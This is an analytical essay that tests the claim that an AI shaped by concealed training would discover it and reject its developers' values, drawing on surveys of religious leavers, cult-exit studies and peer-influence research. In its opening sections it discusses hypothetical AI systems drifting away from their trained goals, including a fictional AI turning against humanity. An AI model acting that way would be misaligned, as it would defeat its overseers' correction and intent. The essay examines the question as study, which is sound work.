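# Why Young People Reject Their Upbringing, and Whether Concealed Training Would Be Rejected Too

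## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Many children grow up to reject values they learned from their parents, schools and congregations. This interests people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because training an AI system is in some ways like raising a child. A developer chooses what the system learns from, rewards some behavior and discourages other behavior, and hopes that the resulting values will last once the system can think for itself. Some writers expect that they will not last, and in particular that a system whose developers shaped it covertly will discover this and reject the values. Others doubt that young people reject their upbringing for any such reason. The disagreement is first about human beings, and there is evidence on it, but the claim must be stated more precisely before it can be tested against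 that evidence.

### The analogy as its users give it

Raemon's LessWrong post *The title is reasonable* (2025) gives a typical version of the claim. It defends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Some of the comments discuss Sable, a fictional AI from the book. On Raemon's reading, Sable starts out with a jumble of trained habits, some of which conflict. Given time to examine itself, it notices the conflicts, starts to resolve them, and ends up with goals its owners would not have chosen. A commenter, David Johnston, objected that Sable would resolve the conflicts using habits its owners had trained into it, and that a war with humanity looks like a poor choice by the standard of those habits.

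Raemon answered that this holds only if the training really worked, and compared it to parents who raise a child in a religion or ideology that is not the best thing for the child. The parents often succeed up to a point, and the child loves them and cares about the ideology in some way. But the child often manoeuvres out of their control as a teenager, having gained more freedom to act and more ability to think things through.

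Scher (2022) had already made this comparison in *Analogy of AI Alignment as Raising a Child?*, using the example of a Mormon family that wants its children to be Mormon. He had in mind stories like *Educated*, Tara Westover's memoir, in which parents try extremely hard and sometimes fail. He thought the comparison apt because he expected an advanced AI to have goals besides those its makers give it. A commenter under his post pointed out that the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths also uses parenthood, but as "a kind of proof of concept", because people have always had to instil values in their children, strange new minds that would one day take over from them. Since the analogy can support alarm and encouragement equally well, it would help to have data.

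Another version of the claim blames hypocrisy. Strict parents give a child a long list of rules, which work while the child is small. Then the child runs into situations that the rules don't fit, notices that the parents break them too, and rebels. *Why teens defy* (University of Rochester, 2025) offers some support for the idea that example matters. It reports research in which teenagers heeded warnings more when their parents modelled their own values and showed understanding. But heeding a warning about drinking or skipping school is very different from keeping a religion. Hypocrisy is also different from concealment, since parents can be open about every aim and method of an upbringing and still fail to live by what they teach.

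None of these versions involves concealment. The teenager in Raemon's comparison knows which religion her parents are raising her in, and so does Scher's Mormon child. If such children leave, they are not reacting to the discovery that someone has been shaping their values, though they may have learned something about how or why. Raemon's teenager also escapes her parents' control, which is different from rejecting what they taught her, since many people move out and keep their religion.

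So the claim about covert shaping adds to the analogy and draws on a separate intuition, that people may care about a relative for the relative's own sake and still turn against that relative when they discover a plan to control them. This is psychologically plausible, but it may not have much to do with why young people leave.

### Hiding the fact, the method or the purpose

In this report, an inherited value is a value, belief or loyalty that a person holds because of how others brought them up. Concealed training means shaping the values of a learner, either a child or an AI system, while hiding from the learner that it is happening, how it is done or why.

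A teacher can hide the fact of the training, its method or its purpose, and it makes a difference which. In an invented example, Ruth's parents want her to stay in their church. If they ask an older cousin to befriend her and bring her to the youth group, and Ruth believes the friendship simply happened, they have hidden the fact that anyone is shaping her in this way. If she knows they want her to be devout, but not that they went through the school's reading lists and moved her out of a class because of what they found, they have hidden a method. If she knows about the lessons, the cousin and the reading lists, but believes her parents did it all for the good of her soul when her father's business depends on customers from the congregation, they have hidden the purpose.

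In an ordinary religious upbringing, parents rarely hide the fact that they are training their child. They fairly often hide their methods, and perhaps more often their purposes, sometimes even from themselves. A finding about people who discovered a hidden purpose may not apply to people who discovered that someone had arranged their friendships, so anyone citing evidence on concealed training has to say what the parents concealed.

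### From discovery to rejection

The claim is that the learner discovers the shaping, judges it to be manipulation, and rejects the values for that reason. If any of these three steps is rare, the whole sequence is rare. Even if each step happened half the time after the ones before it, only one learner in eight would complete all three.

The most developed argument about discovery concerns AI. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers a developer who wants an AI to believe that the Earth is flat. Training it on doctored texts may work while the AI is weak, but should stop working as the AI gets better at prediction. Evidence that the Earth is round shows up in ships on the horizon, the orbits of the planets and the lengths of shadows, and a mind that predicts well does so partly by investigating such anomalies. A scientist who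 was made to forget that the Earth is round would work it out again. The supplement allows that a civilisation with a really deep understanding of minds might build a mind that kept the false belief, but holds that nothing like today's methods would be enough.

This argument works well for the shape of the Earth. How far it applies to an upbringing depends on how many independent traces the hidden thing leaves. The evidence that somebody trained a given AI system is about as strong as the evidence that the Earth is round, and a bright child will eventually notice that other families live differently. Methods leave fewer traces, such as an altered reading list or a note in a school file, and purposes may leave hardly any. Ruth could read every piece of paper in the house and still not know whether her father took her to church because he believed in God or because it was good for business.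 Greater intelligence would not help her much if there were nothing to find. The argument is therefore strongest for the fact that a child or an AI system was shaped at all, which is what parents hide least often.

Perceived manipulation is the learner's own judgement that deceit or undue pressure shaped their values. A learner can find out a great deal about their training without making that judgement. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the AI company wants its model Claude to have, gives a rule of thumb for Claude's influence on people that fits parents too. Influence is suspect if the person exerting it would not be comfortable sharing it, or expects the other person to be upset on learning of it. One condition can hold without the other. Ruth's parents might be uncomfortable telling her about the cousin, while Ruth at twenty-five might find it funny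 or touching.

Researchers have to measure whether people are upset by manipulation separately from whether they give up their values. If manipulation just means influence that upsets people when they learn of it, then people who correctly judge that someone manipulated them are upset by definition. It doesn't follow that they give up their values.

Learners can also get the judgement wrong. *Being honest with AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that because developers routinely test AI systems on made-up scenarios, a system could reasonably distrust what they tell it, even when it is true. A teenager who has caught her parents in one lie may likewise mistake chance for a plan. Anthropic describes a case that involves no deceit, in which flawed training accidentally gives a model mistaken beliefs or bad values, possibly without the model being aware of them. A suspicious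 learner who uncovers such a flaw may take the mistake for concealed training.

Rejection for that reason is the hardest link to establish. Ruth may find out about the cousin, call it manipulation, stop speaking to her parents, and still believe every word of the creed. Or she may have stopped believing a year earlier and cite the cousin because it is a reason she can give to other people. Or she may lose her faith because of something else she learns at the same time, such as proof among her parents' letters that the founder of the church forged its central document. That proof would have been just as damaging if her parents had read it out to her. Ruth's case supports the claim only if she drops the values because of how her parents gave them to her.

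### The rival view and a test for it

According to the rival view, young people mostly reject their upbringing because of orthogonal pressures, which are causes of value change that would have been just as effective if the upbringing had been fully open. The main candidates are peer norms, desires that conflict with the upbringing, and facts the young person had not known.

Parts of this view appeared in the same LessWrong discussion. Johnston, replying to Raemon, suggested that it may be very hard for anyone, human or AI, to preserve values deliberately from one generation to the next. Values would then go astray because the environment wears them down, without anyone choosing bad ones. 1a3orn, another commenter under *The title is reasonable*, went further, arguing that working out one's true values is "almost completely engulfed and totally dominated by community and friends" and by the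 rest of the environment, though people like to describe it as something they do alone, by looking inward. In 1a3orn's account, the people around someone bring some inner conflicts to the surface, leave others buried, and supply ready-made ways of resolving them. Before changing a value, people also think a lot, much of it unconsciously, about how others will react. Most people explain someone else's values by pointing to that person's friends, and 1a3orn proposes that they explain their own the same way.

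1a3orn called this speculative and was unsure how much of it to believe. Raemon thought it was a pretty good point about people but doubted that it would carry over to AI systems, which lack the social machinery. In another reply, a commenter brought up Jeremy Bentham, who concluded that animal welfare matters morally and that there is nothing wrong with homosexuality, and asked whether he got there by forecasting how his acquaintances would react. The commenter granted that most value formation is social, but not all of it, and thought that people differ in how much a conflict among their own values bothers them, whatever their surroundings. That seems right, and it makes the dispute about how much of value formation is social.

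The rival view also does not imply that inherited values are fragile. Johnston describes an environment that wears values down, but 1a3orn used much the same premise to suggest that an AI under its developers' control might partly take on their values, since the developers are a large part of its environment. An environment can also preserve inherited values, as when a young person's friends all belong to the church she was raised in.

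We can test whether a pressure is orthogonal by asking whether the person would have left even if the parents had been open about the same upbringing. If Ruth drifts away at university because none of her new friends go to church, she almost certainly would have. The answer is also yes if she leaves because she has fallen in love with a woman and the church forbids it. If she leaves because of the cousin, and would have stayed had the friendship been what it seemed, the answer is no, and the concealment caused her to leave.

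Some methods work only if they are concealed. If Ruth's parents had told her about the arrangement with the cousin, she might never have gone to the youth group, and she would then have had no faith to leave. A fair test therefore compares young people who hold the value at a given age, say fifteen, some from open homes and some from covert ones. The groups must be alike in everything except the concealment, because no single person can be raised both ways.

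The two views make different predictions for such groups. If the concealment claim is right, young people who find out about covert shaping should leave more often than similar young people from open homes, and their doubts should start after the discovery. Those who find out about it but think it harmless should mostly stay. If the rival view is right, concealment should make little difference when peers, desires and new facts are the same.

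### Share and strength

Even with good data, the result is easy to misread because a cause can matter in two ways. A cause's share is the fraction of all departures from an upbringing that it brings about. Its strength is how much more likely a person is to leave when the cause is present than when it is absent. The two can differ greatly, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 people whose parents all raised them covertly.

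| Invented example | People | Leave | Rate of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover the shaping | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Do not discover it | 950 | 285 | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 325 | 32.5% |

Discovery can strongly affect whether a person leaves and still account for a small share of departures, because few people discover the shaping. Discoverers leave at a rate of 80%, against 30% for everyone else, but they make up only 40 of the 325 leavers, or about 12%. Even that overstates discovery's share. If the 50 discoverers were otherwise like everyone else, 15 of them would have left anyway, so discovery caused 25 departures, a little under 8% of the total. Someone who interviewed all the leavers would rarely hear about discovery and might conclude that it hardly matters. If everyone discovered the shaping and left at the same 80% rate, 800 would leave, about 500 of them because of the discovery.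 Its share of departures would rise to over 60%, though its effect on each person would be no stronger.

A cause that accounts for a large share of departures is not necessarily strong either. Suppose that 10% of the same population would leave under no particular pressure, and that peers raise everyone's chance of leaving by 20 percentage points. Peers then cause about 200 of the 325 departures, eight times as many as discovery, because everyone has peers and few people discover anything. Yet peers raise a person's chance of leaving by less than half as much as discovery does.

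A bishop who wants to know why attendance has fallen should ask about shares, which are the most that surveys of people who have left a religion can measure. Anyone asking what would happen if nearly every learner found out, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument suggests a capable AI would, needs to know the strength.

The strength is also the harder of the two to estimate. The figure of 800 assumes that the other 950 people would respond as the 50 did, which may not hold, because people who go through their parents' letters may already have begun to doubt. If 70% of those 50 would have left without finding anything, discovery added 10 percentage points rather than 50. If it also added 10 points for the other 950, about 420 people would leave under universal discovery instead of 800.

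The table also has no row for children whose parents raised them in the same church openly, and without one we can't tell whether concealment made more children leave. If 300 in every 1,000 openly raised children leave, concealment lost the church 25 people. But children may also resist when their parents state their aims outright. If 400 of the openly raised children leave, concealment kept 75 people in the church, even though discovery is a strong cause of leaving. That advantage would last only as long as few people found out. If everyone found out and 80% left, the covert church would lose 800 people, compared with 400 for the open one.

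## Reading the reasons that leavers give

Pollsters have asked thousands of Americans why they left their religion, and sociologists and psychologists have asked the same of several hundred former members of groups that critics accused of brainwashing. Manipulation hardly appears in the poll results, but it was the most important reason for leaving in one survey of former group members. Most of this difference comes from who answered and what the questionnaires allowed them to say.

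### What Americans say about leaving

The fullest recent figures come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) draws on two Pew surveys. A survey of 36,908 adults from July 2023 to March 2024 measured how many people had left their religion, and a follow-up survey of 8,937 adults in May 2025 covered their reasons.

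About 35% of American adults have a different religious identity from the one they were raised in. That includes 20% who left a religion for none, 10% who left one religion for another, and about 3% who grew up with no religion and later adopted one. The figure excludes moves within Protestantism, such as from Methodist to Baptist. Of those who switched, 85% say they had done so by age 30, including 46% who switched as children or teenagers.

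The researchers gave 2,277 people who had left a childhood religion twelve possible reasons for leaving and asked how important each had been. The reasons most often rated extremely or very important were no longer believing the religion's teachings (46%), the religion not mattering in their life (38%), gradually drifting away (38%), the religion's teachings on social and political issues (34%), and scandals involving clergy or other leaders (32%). Fewer than one in ten gave that rating to marrying someone of another religion or moving to a new community. People who had joined another religion gave rather different answers, with 48% saying they had felt called to the new faith and 45% saying the old one had not met their spiritual needs.

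*Religious Change in America* has similar figures from late 2023. PRRI, another American polling organisation, surveyed more than 5,600 adults but asked for reasons only from those who had left a religion for none. Of these leavers, 67% said they had stopped believing, up from 60% in 2016. The share citing their religion's teachings about gay and lesbian people, or its treatment of them, rose more, from 29% to 47%, and the share citing clergy sexual abuse rose from 19% to 31%. In 2023, 32% also said the religion had been bad for their mental health, and 41% said their family had never been that religious, so this group had rather little to reject.

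Some of these reasons seem to support the rival view. A quarrel over homosexuality or politics could drive people out of a church however openly their parents had raised them in it, and people who say they drifted away don't seem to have made any dramatic discovery. But the most common answer, that they stopped believing, adds little to the fact that they left, because it doesn't explain what ended the belief. It could have been a book, a boyfriend, or finding out that their parents had lied to them. People who reject their upbringing because of concealed training also stop believing, so they could truthfully give the same answer.

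### Childhood religion as leavers remember it

Pew also asked people what their religious upbringing had been like, so leavers can be compared with stayers. Of those who grew up in a religion and remember the experience as mostly positive, 84% still have that religion. Of those who remember it as mostly negative, only 24% do, and 69% now have no religion.

Bad experiences may drive children out, but Alper and colleagues point out that people who have left may also look back on their childhood more darkly than people who have stayed. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that a negative experience makes leaving much more likely but explains a modest share of departures. Only 6% of adults describe their childhood experience of religion as mostly negative. If three quarters of them have left, those leavers make up under 5% of adults. Since 30% of adults have left a religion, that is about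 15% of all leavers. The share who left because they felt manipulated could be somewhat higher, because someone who felt that way might have answered "some of both", as 23% of adults did.

The researchers also scored how religious people's childhood homes were, based on how often they had gone to services, how often their parents had talked about religion, how many practices such as bedtime prayers they had kept up, and how religious they considered the household. Among people from the most religious homes, 82% have kept their childhood religion, compared with 77% and 62% in the two middle groups and 47% in the least religious group. These scores rely on memory too, but people probably remember whether they went to church every week more accurately than whether they liked it.

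The most religious homes lose the fewest children, so heavy religious training probably doesn't commonly provoke rebellion. But these figures are little evidence of how much parents hide from their children, and covert shaping could be more common in mildly religious homes.

### Reasons missing from the lists

Neither Pew's list of twelve reasons nor PRRI's list of six included being manipulated. Leavers who felt manipulated had to choose a related reason, such as scandals or mental health. Ruth, in the earlier invented example, could have told Pew that she no longer believed the teachings, but no option would have covered the cousin her parents sent. So these ratings aren't evidence that perceived manipulation is rare.

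The lists don't support the rival view either. Its leading explanation is peer influence, but neither list includes friends or wanting to do something that the religion forbade.

After the list, Pew asked people to describe any other important reasons in their own words. The researchers sorted the replies into categories, with up to three for each person. The table shows some of these categories alongside the answers to the list.

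| Reason | Rated extremely or very important on the list | Volunteered in the person's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped believing the teachings | 46% | 24% |
| Religion not important in their life | 38% | 1% |
| Gradually drifted away | 38% | 2% |
| Teachings on social and political issues | 34% | 3% |
| Treatment of women | 26% | 1% |

Alper and colleagues have no category for manipulation among the reasons people volunteered. The nearest categories are bad experiences with members of the congregation or religion (10%), the views or behavior of the clergy or hierarchy (5%) and a general distrust of organised religion (5%). Another 6% said they had never identified strongly with the religion or had not chosen it. Not having chosen your religion is a complaint about upbringing, but it applies to even the most open upbringing as much as to a covert one. Another 3% had learned more about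 the religion's tenets or history, and some of them may have felt that their church had kept this information from them.

Pew made separate categories for answers that only 1% of people gave, so it would probably have made one for complaints about manipulation if a sizeable number of people had volunteered them. This is some evidence against perceived manipulation being a common reason for leaving, but it isn't strong, because the table also shows that answers depend heavily on which reasons are listed. About nineteen times as many people endorsed drifting away as volunteered it. That is partly because the open question asked for other reasons, so people had no need to repeat themselves, and a third of them left it blank. Still, if the list had included "I felt manipulated", quite a few people might have ticked it, including some who had never put it to themselves in those words.

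Responses to another Pew question suggest that some people would have chosen that answer. Among people with no religion, 49% said distrust of religious leaders was an extremely or very important reason for having none. But people can distrust religious leaders in general without thinking that anyone used deceit to shape their own values.

### Two studies of people who left accused groups

In the dispute over new religious groups that began in the 1970s, critics' main charge was manipulation. They called the groups cults and said the groups brainwashed recruits. Some families arranged a deprogramming, an organised and sometimes forcible attempt to talk a member out of the group. Researchers who interviewed former members therefore asked directly about manipulation and got very different answers.

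Wright (1984), in *Post-involvement attitudes of voluntary defectors from controversial new religious movements*, interviewed 45 people who had left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God. All had left voluntarily, without an organised intervention to remove them or talk them out. He found them through posters and newspaper advertisements at universities in the northeastern United States, and through earlier participants. Asked how they now felt about their time in the group, 67% said they were wiser for the experience, 9% (four people) chose "duped/brainwashed" and 7% chose "angry". The other option was indifference.

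His interviewees generally left for one of four reasons:

- Their isolation from the outside world had broken down.
- They had formed a close relationship with one person, which conflicted with the communal life of the group.
- They had stopped believing that the group was succeeding in its aim of transforming the world.
- They had seen that the group did not live up to its own ideals.

The first two are pressures unrelated to concealment, since contact with outsiders or falling in love would have pulled people away from even a perfectly candid group. The third is learning that a prediction had failed. The fourth comes closest to a complaint about deceit, but it is mainly about hypocrisy rather than concealment.

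James Beckford, another sociologist, gave a gloomier account in *Cult Controversies* (1985), though he did not give manipulation a much larger role. He interviewed 26 former members of the Unification Church, mostly in Britain, along with relatives and anti-cult activists. The former members complained of exhaustion, poor food, endless fund-raising, emotional cruelty, and rigid leaders who lived much better than they did. Conflicts of belief were not usually why they left. Many had suppressed doubts for a long time and then left impulsively after a chance conversation or a bout of homesickness. They also suffered more than Wright's account might suggest, with shame, guilt and confusion that often lasted six months or longer. Beckford estimated that about three quarters of British recruits left within a year of joining, so the church's methods did not hold most people for long.

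In a larger survey, reported in *The Group Psychological Abuse Scale* (1994), Chambers, Langone and colleagues collected questionnaires from 308 former members of 101 groups. Respondents rated reasons for leaving on a five-point scale on which 1 meant very important and 2 meant important. They rated becoming aware of being manipulated as the most important reason, with a mean of 1.59, followed by a disillusioning experience with the leader (1.65), feeling abused or exploited (1.73) and time spent away from the group (1.98).

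All four reasons were rated important or higher on average, and the gap of 0.06 between the first two could easily be chance in a sample of this size, so the order matters less than it may seem. Learning that a leader is a fraud and learning that he has manipulated you may also be the same event. Still, a great many of these people said they left partly because they had realised someone was manipulating them, which is much closer to the concealment claim than anything in the polls.

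### Why the answers differ

| | Wright | Chambers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 45 | 308 |
| Groups they had left | 3 | 101 |
| How researchers found them | University posters, newspaper advertisements, acquaintances | Networks of former members, cult educators |
| Left without outside help | All | 60% |
| What they answered | Which of four descriptions fits you now? | How important was each reason for leaving? |
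| Manipulation | 9% chose "duped/brainwashed" | Mean of 1.59, the highest-rated reason |

Recruitment explains much of the difference. Chambers and colleagues sent questionnaires to 375 members of a national network of former cult members and to about 200 others on the mailing list of the American Family Foundation, an organisation concerned with cults. Cult educators distributed the remaining questionnaires. This was a sensible way to recruit, because the researchers were developing a measure of psychological abuse and wanted people who had experienced it. They cautioned that the sample might not represent former members in general, though it probably represented reasonably well the former members who come into contact with such organisations.

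Such people may be a small minority. Langone's *Questionnaire Study Preliminary Report*, on the same survey, reports that about two thirds of respondents knew former members of their group who had never been in touch with a helping organisation, and that these respondents knew about 28 each on average. Some respondents must have known the same people, and a few who knew very many may have raised the average, but the survey evidently missed a lot of former members. We don't know how they would have rated manipulation.

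The questions also differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. Wright asked people for one description of how they felt afterwards. In the 1994 survey, people could call every reason very important, and many seem to have come close to doing so. A woman who had left because she saw through her recruiters might well say, a few years later, that she was wiser for the experience. Wright noted that some people gave this answer to salvage something from what they regarded as a mistake. He nevertheless concluded that 91% felt their participation had been entirely voluntary. That is exactly the percentage who did not choose "duped/brainwashed", and it is a lot to infer from their choosing another answer.

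Deprogrammers and the organisations around them can also influence the reasons leavers give. Deprogrammers justify their work by saying that the group has brainwashed the member, so a successful deprogramming generally leaves the member believing it. Solomon (1981), who studied former members of the Unification Church, argued that contact with the anti-cult movement shapes their attitudes, whether they sought it or had it imposed on them. Lewis (1986), in *Reconstructing the "Cult" Experience*, tested this on 154 former members of controversial groups and found that those with more contact tended to have more negative and stereotyped attitudes. *Post-Involvement Attitudes*, a later book chapter by Lewis, adds that former members of two other groups were generally positive about those groups. Galanter (1983), in *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, studied 66 people an average of 3.8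 years after they had left. Most remained notably loyal to the church and its beliefs. Those who had been deprogrammed were more negative, and had gone on to coerce other members into leaving.

Deprogramming alone can't explain the 1994 result, because only 13% of that sample had been involuntarily deprogrammed and 17% had gone through exit counselling, the voluntary counterpart. Langone reports in *Changes in the North American Cult Awareness Movement* that in a 1978 survey drawn from the same sort of network, 70% had been deprogrammed and 76% came from just five groups, so this objection applies much more to the earlier sample.

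Milder contact was very common, though. In Langone's figures, 63% had had moderate or extensive contact with organisations or people concerned about cults, and only 9% had had none. Seventy percent said this contact had made them feel more negative about their group, although three quarters reported little or no pressure to adopt the helpers' attitudes. On average, respondents had been out of their group for 29 months before they first made contact. If they learned only then to call their experience manipulation, that idea can't have been why they left, although they may have had the same suspicion earlier in other words.

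### The case that Wright undercounts manipulation

Critics of this argument reply that the causation may run the other way. People who feel that a group deceived them are more likely to seek help, while those with fond memories have no reason to. The organisations may also help former members recognise a real deception, rather than persuade them that one occurred.

Arthur Dole, a psychologist who worked on the 1994 survey, made the most detailed attack on Wright's evidence. Wright's monograph *Leaving Cults* (1987) compared his 45 leavers with 45 current members. In a *Book Review* of the monograph, Dole (1991) objected that the samples were small and had not been shown to be representative. He added that the groups themselves had provided access to the current members, and that the leavers had had little to do with anti-cult organisations, so naturally they did not use terms like "mind control".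 He also objected that Wright had never defined brainwashing. Dole took it to mean a process of manipulation, social influence or control, and went through the published interviews to show how easily he could find it there. One former member recalled, "they tell you if you leave the movement you are spiritually dead". Another remembered his shock when a supposedly sinless leader said that lying and stealing were not wrong.

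Dole admitted that he was selecting quotations to make a point. He is right that people can describe manipulation without having a word for it, so Wright's 9% may be too low. But the threat of spiritual death is open pressure, and a definition that includes all social influence would also cover what an ordinary congregation does every Sunday. To support the concealment claim, Dole would need leavers who recognised that someone had covertly shaped them and left for that reason. His quotations mostly show people who were pressured or disillusioned.

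Better support comes from a Spanish survey of 101 former members of abusive groups, published in 2009. Most had left without any intervention, and they stressed deception and manipulation among their reasons. People who had been in contact with cult-awareness associations gave much the same reasons as people who had not, but were more likely to mention their family's intervention. If the associations had planted the idea of manipulation, the two sets of answers should have differed on that point. But the participants had identified themselves as former members of abusive groups, so anyone who felt merely wiser for the experience would have been unlikely to volunteer, whether or not they had been in contact with an association.

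The dispute sometimes became one over whether to listen to former members at all. *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) describes how prominent sociologists began in the late 1970s to treat them as unreliable sources of embellished atrocity tales. By the early 1990s Bryan Wilson, a leading scholar of sects, wanted researchers and courts to avoid them entirely. That goes too far, because everyone learns to describe their past partly from other people, including leavers who stay on good terms with friends in the group. Lewis's correlation is a reason to ask former members whom they have been talking to, but it doesn't show whether their accounts are true.

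Perceived manipulation is a real motive for some adults who leave such groups, and some report it without any deprogrammer's help. The share of departures it causes is unknown. Wright's 9% measures a feeling people had after leaving, and a mean of 1.59, from a sample the researchers found through cult-awareness networks, can't be converted into a share of departures.

### Joining a group and growing up in one

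A more basic difficulty in applying these studies to upbringing is that the people in them had joined their groups. Most had grown up elsewhere, so the beliefs they later rejected were not inherited values. In the 1994 survey, they were on average almost 25 when they joined, about two months after their first contact with the group.

Their upbringing may even be what led such people to leave the group. In a study of how families affect voluntary departures, Wright and Piper (1986) concluded that parental disapproval was the most important factor in a young person's leaving. Those parents were outside the group and wanted their child back, whereas the parents of a young Mormon who leaves home and church are inside the group and want their child to stay. The adult recruit can also remember what she believed before, and usually has old friends who can say how she has changed. A child who has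 known nothing else has no earlier beliefs to remember and no such friends, which should make covert shaping harder to notice. It is hard to guess whether this would also make discovering the shaping more upsetting.

*Religious Disaffiliation of the Second-Generation from Alternative Religious Groups*, a master's thesis (Gordey, 2008), notes that almost all the literature on leaving such groups concerns the first generation rather than people born into them. Gordey analysed published autobiographies by people who had been born into alternative religious groups or brought into them as children. The groups included the Children of God, the Rajneeshees and the Unification Church. The resulting model has four factors: abuses of personhood, institutional abuses, contact with outside society and religious hypocrisy.

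The first includes beatings and sexual, emotional and spiritual abuse, and the second covers harm to family life and education. Gordey does not list discovering that someone had secretly shaped one's beliefs as a separate factor, though some of what Gordey counts as spiritual or emotional abuse could involve it. Wright's list also includes contact with outsiders and hypocrisy, so the two generations may leave for partly similar reasons.

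Memoirs are a poor basis for estimating how common each reason is. Publishers want extraordinary stories, and someone who drifted away from the Hare Krishnas out of boredom would have trouble selling one. Gordey found only one autobiography by a second-generation member who had stayed. The Pew and PRRI surveys are still the broadest evidence on people who left the belief they grew up in, despite the questions they left out.

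### From reasons to causes

Even a questionnaire with every relevant option would record what people now think about a decision they often made years ago. The PRRI figures on gay and lesbian people show how such accounts can change. In 2023, 35% of leavers aged 65 and over cited the issue. Most of them had probably left by 1988, because they had all turned 30 by then and Pew finds that even Americans of that age who switched mostly did so before 30. Yet 35% is higher than the 29% that PRRI found among leavers of all ages in 2016. Some of the older leavers have therefore revised their reasons, unless their age group used to cite the issue unusually often, which would be strange when it now cites it least. They needn't be lying, since PRRI asks why people no longer identify with their childhood religion, and a person's reason for staying away at 70 may differ from her reason for leaving at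 20.

Researchers also revise their accounts. Langone (1993), in *Research on Destructive Cults*, quotes the sociologist Robert Balch, who had lived with a UFO group to observe it. When he first came back, Balch gave talks stressing how voluntary membership was, to correct lurid press stories about mind control. He appreciated how much subtle social pressure there had been only after he interviewed people who had left and reread his field notes. He admitted that his wish to defend the group had biased what he reported. Members can also miss such pressure, since a trained observer taking notes did.

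Some reported reasons deserve more trust because they fit something else we know about the person. In the PRRI survey, 73% of LGBTQ leavers cited the treatment of gay and lesbian people, compared with 41% of other leavers. Former Catholics cited clergy abuse nearly twice as often as former members of other religions (45% against 24%). If these issues really influenced people's decisions to leave, we would expect those with more at stake to cite them more often. We could check complaints of manipulation in a similar way, by testing whether they are more common among leavers whose parents had in fact hidden something, but none of these surveys recorded what parents hid.

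The questions about reasons for leaving also went only to people who had left, so they missed anyone who discovered concealed training, didn't mind it and stayed in the church. Alper and colleagues did ask people with a religion why they keep it, but none of the ten reasons on their list concerns how parents taught it. Without knowing how many people discover concealed training and stay, one can't estimate how strongly the discovery drives people to leave.

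Self-reports probably reveal some causes better than others. If all of a student's new friends sleep in on Sundays, she may stop going to church without noticing why, and later tell a pollster that it just wasn't important to her. If she finds a letter in which her parents arrange her friendships, she is likely to remember it and talk about it, because it is a distinct event with someone to blame. So when people explain in their own words why they left and seldom mention manipulation, that is some evidence that discovering it doesn't account for a large share of departures. It is much weaker evidence against the influence of friends when they seldom mention those. To learn more, researchers would have to question people at fifteen, before anyone knows who will leave, and again at thirty.

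## Measuring the influence of peers and social norms

Surveying people at fifteen and again at thirty would show who had changed, but not whether their friends had changed them, because people choose friends who resemble them. Suppose Ruth starts to doubt her religion at sixteen and therefore starts spending Sundays with classmates who don't go to church. A researcher who first meets her at eighteen, when she and her friends are all unbelievers, could mistake her friends for the cause of her doubt.

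Sociologists call it selection when people choose friends who are already like them, and influence when friends grow more alike after they meet. A shared cause can also make friends alike, as when a scandal at the local church puts off a whole group at once. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a survey taken at a single moment.

Researchers have found ways round the problem. They can question the same people repeatedly to see whether friends were already alike when they met or became alike later. They can also map every friendship in a school and fit a model in which pupils change both their friends and their views. The best method is to study places where someone else assigns people's companions more or less at random, as many American universities do with first-year roommates.

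### Bennington in the 1930s and afterwards

The most famous study of young people leaving their parents' views behind began in 1935, when the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb started surveying students at Bennington College, the small women's college in rural Vermont where he taught. Most of the students came from affluent, conservative families, and over two thirds of their parents were Republicans. The faculty and the older students leaned well to the left. During the 1936 presidential campaign, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, compared with 15% of third- and fourth-year students.

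Newcomb thought that most of the women had deliberately chosen between their family and the college as a reference group, meaning a group whose standards a person measures herself by. Follow-up studies about 25 and 50 years later found that most of them were still decidedly liberal, and roughly 60% were politically active, mostly as Democrats.

This fits the rival view well. The students moved away from their parents' politics because they lived among people with different politics, and Newcomb's explanation doesn't require anyone to have discovered a deception. But the women were not randomly assigned to Bennington. A family that sends its daughter to a new, experimental college may be less firmly conservative than its vote suggests, and some students may have gone because they already wanted a change. It is also hard to attribute the lasting effect to the college alone. The follow-up in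 the 1960s found that women who had stayed liberal tended to have liberal husbands and friends, so they had partly chosen the surroundings that kept them liberal.

### Roommates assigned by chance

Political scientist Logan Strother and four colleagues came closer to an experiment in a 2021 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They surveyed first-year students at two large American universities in August, before term began, and again the following spring. The 1,641 students in the analysis placed themselves on a five-point scale from far left to far right. Ellwood (2021) explains in *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time* that the universities considered preferences such as room type, location and smoking when they paired roommates. The assignment was therefore not fully random, but it was much closer to random than the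 way people choose friends.

*College roommates influence each other's political ideology* (2021), Strother's summary of the research, reports that students tended to move slightly toward their roommate's political position. Only 24% of all the students gave a different answer in the spring. Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates' political views* reports that more than three quarters of those with a politically different roommate kept the same identity, so they changed their answer about as often as students overall. The roommate seems to have affected which way students moved more than whether they moved, although a five-point scale would miss many small shifts.

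The share of students who called themselves liberal or far left fell from 47% to 44%, so they did not shift left as Bennington's students had. Peers can influence each other without changing the group's average, because two roommates with equal influence move toward each other by the same amount. At Bennington, nearly all the pressure was in one direction. Living with one roommate for seven months is also much less exposure than being surrounded by a whole college for four years, so we can't use the study to estimate how much an entire social world changes people.

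Other roommate studies have mixed results. In his 2005 doctoral dissertation, David Nickerson followed randomly assigned roommates at a private college and found that students' opinions at the start of the year were the best predictor of their opinions at the end. Across a wide range of questions, roommates significantly changed opinions on only two political ones. Students came to think worse of President George W. Bush and better of gay people. A study summarised by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, found a larger effect. White students randomly assigned a black roommate later supported affirmative action more than those with a white roommate, by between a third and half of a standard deviation. This may be because they got to know someone the policy affects, rather than because they felt pressure to agree.

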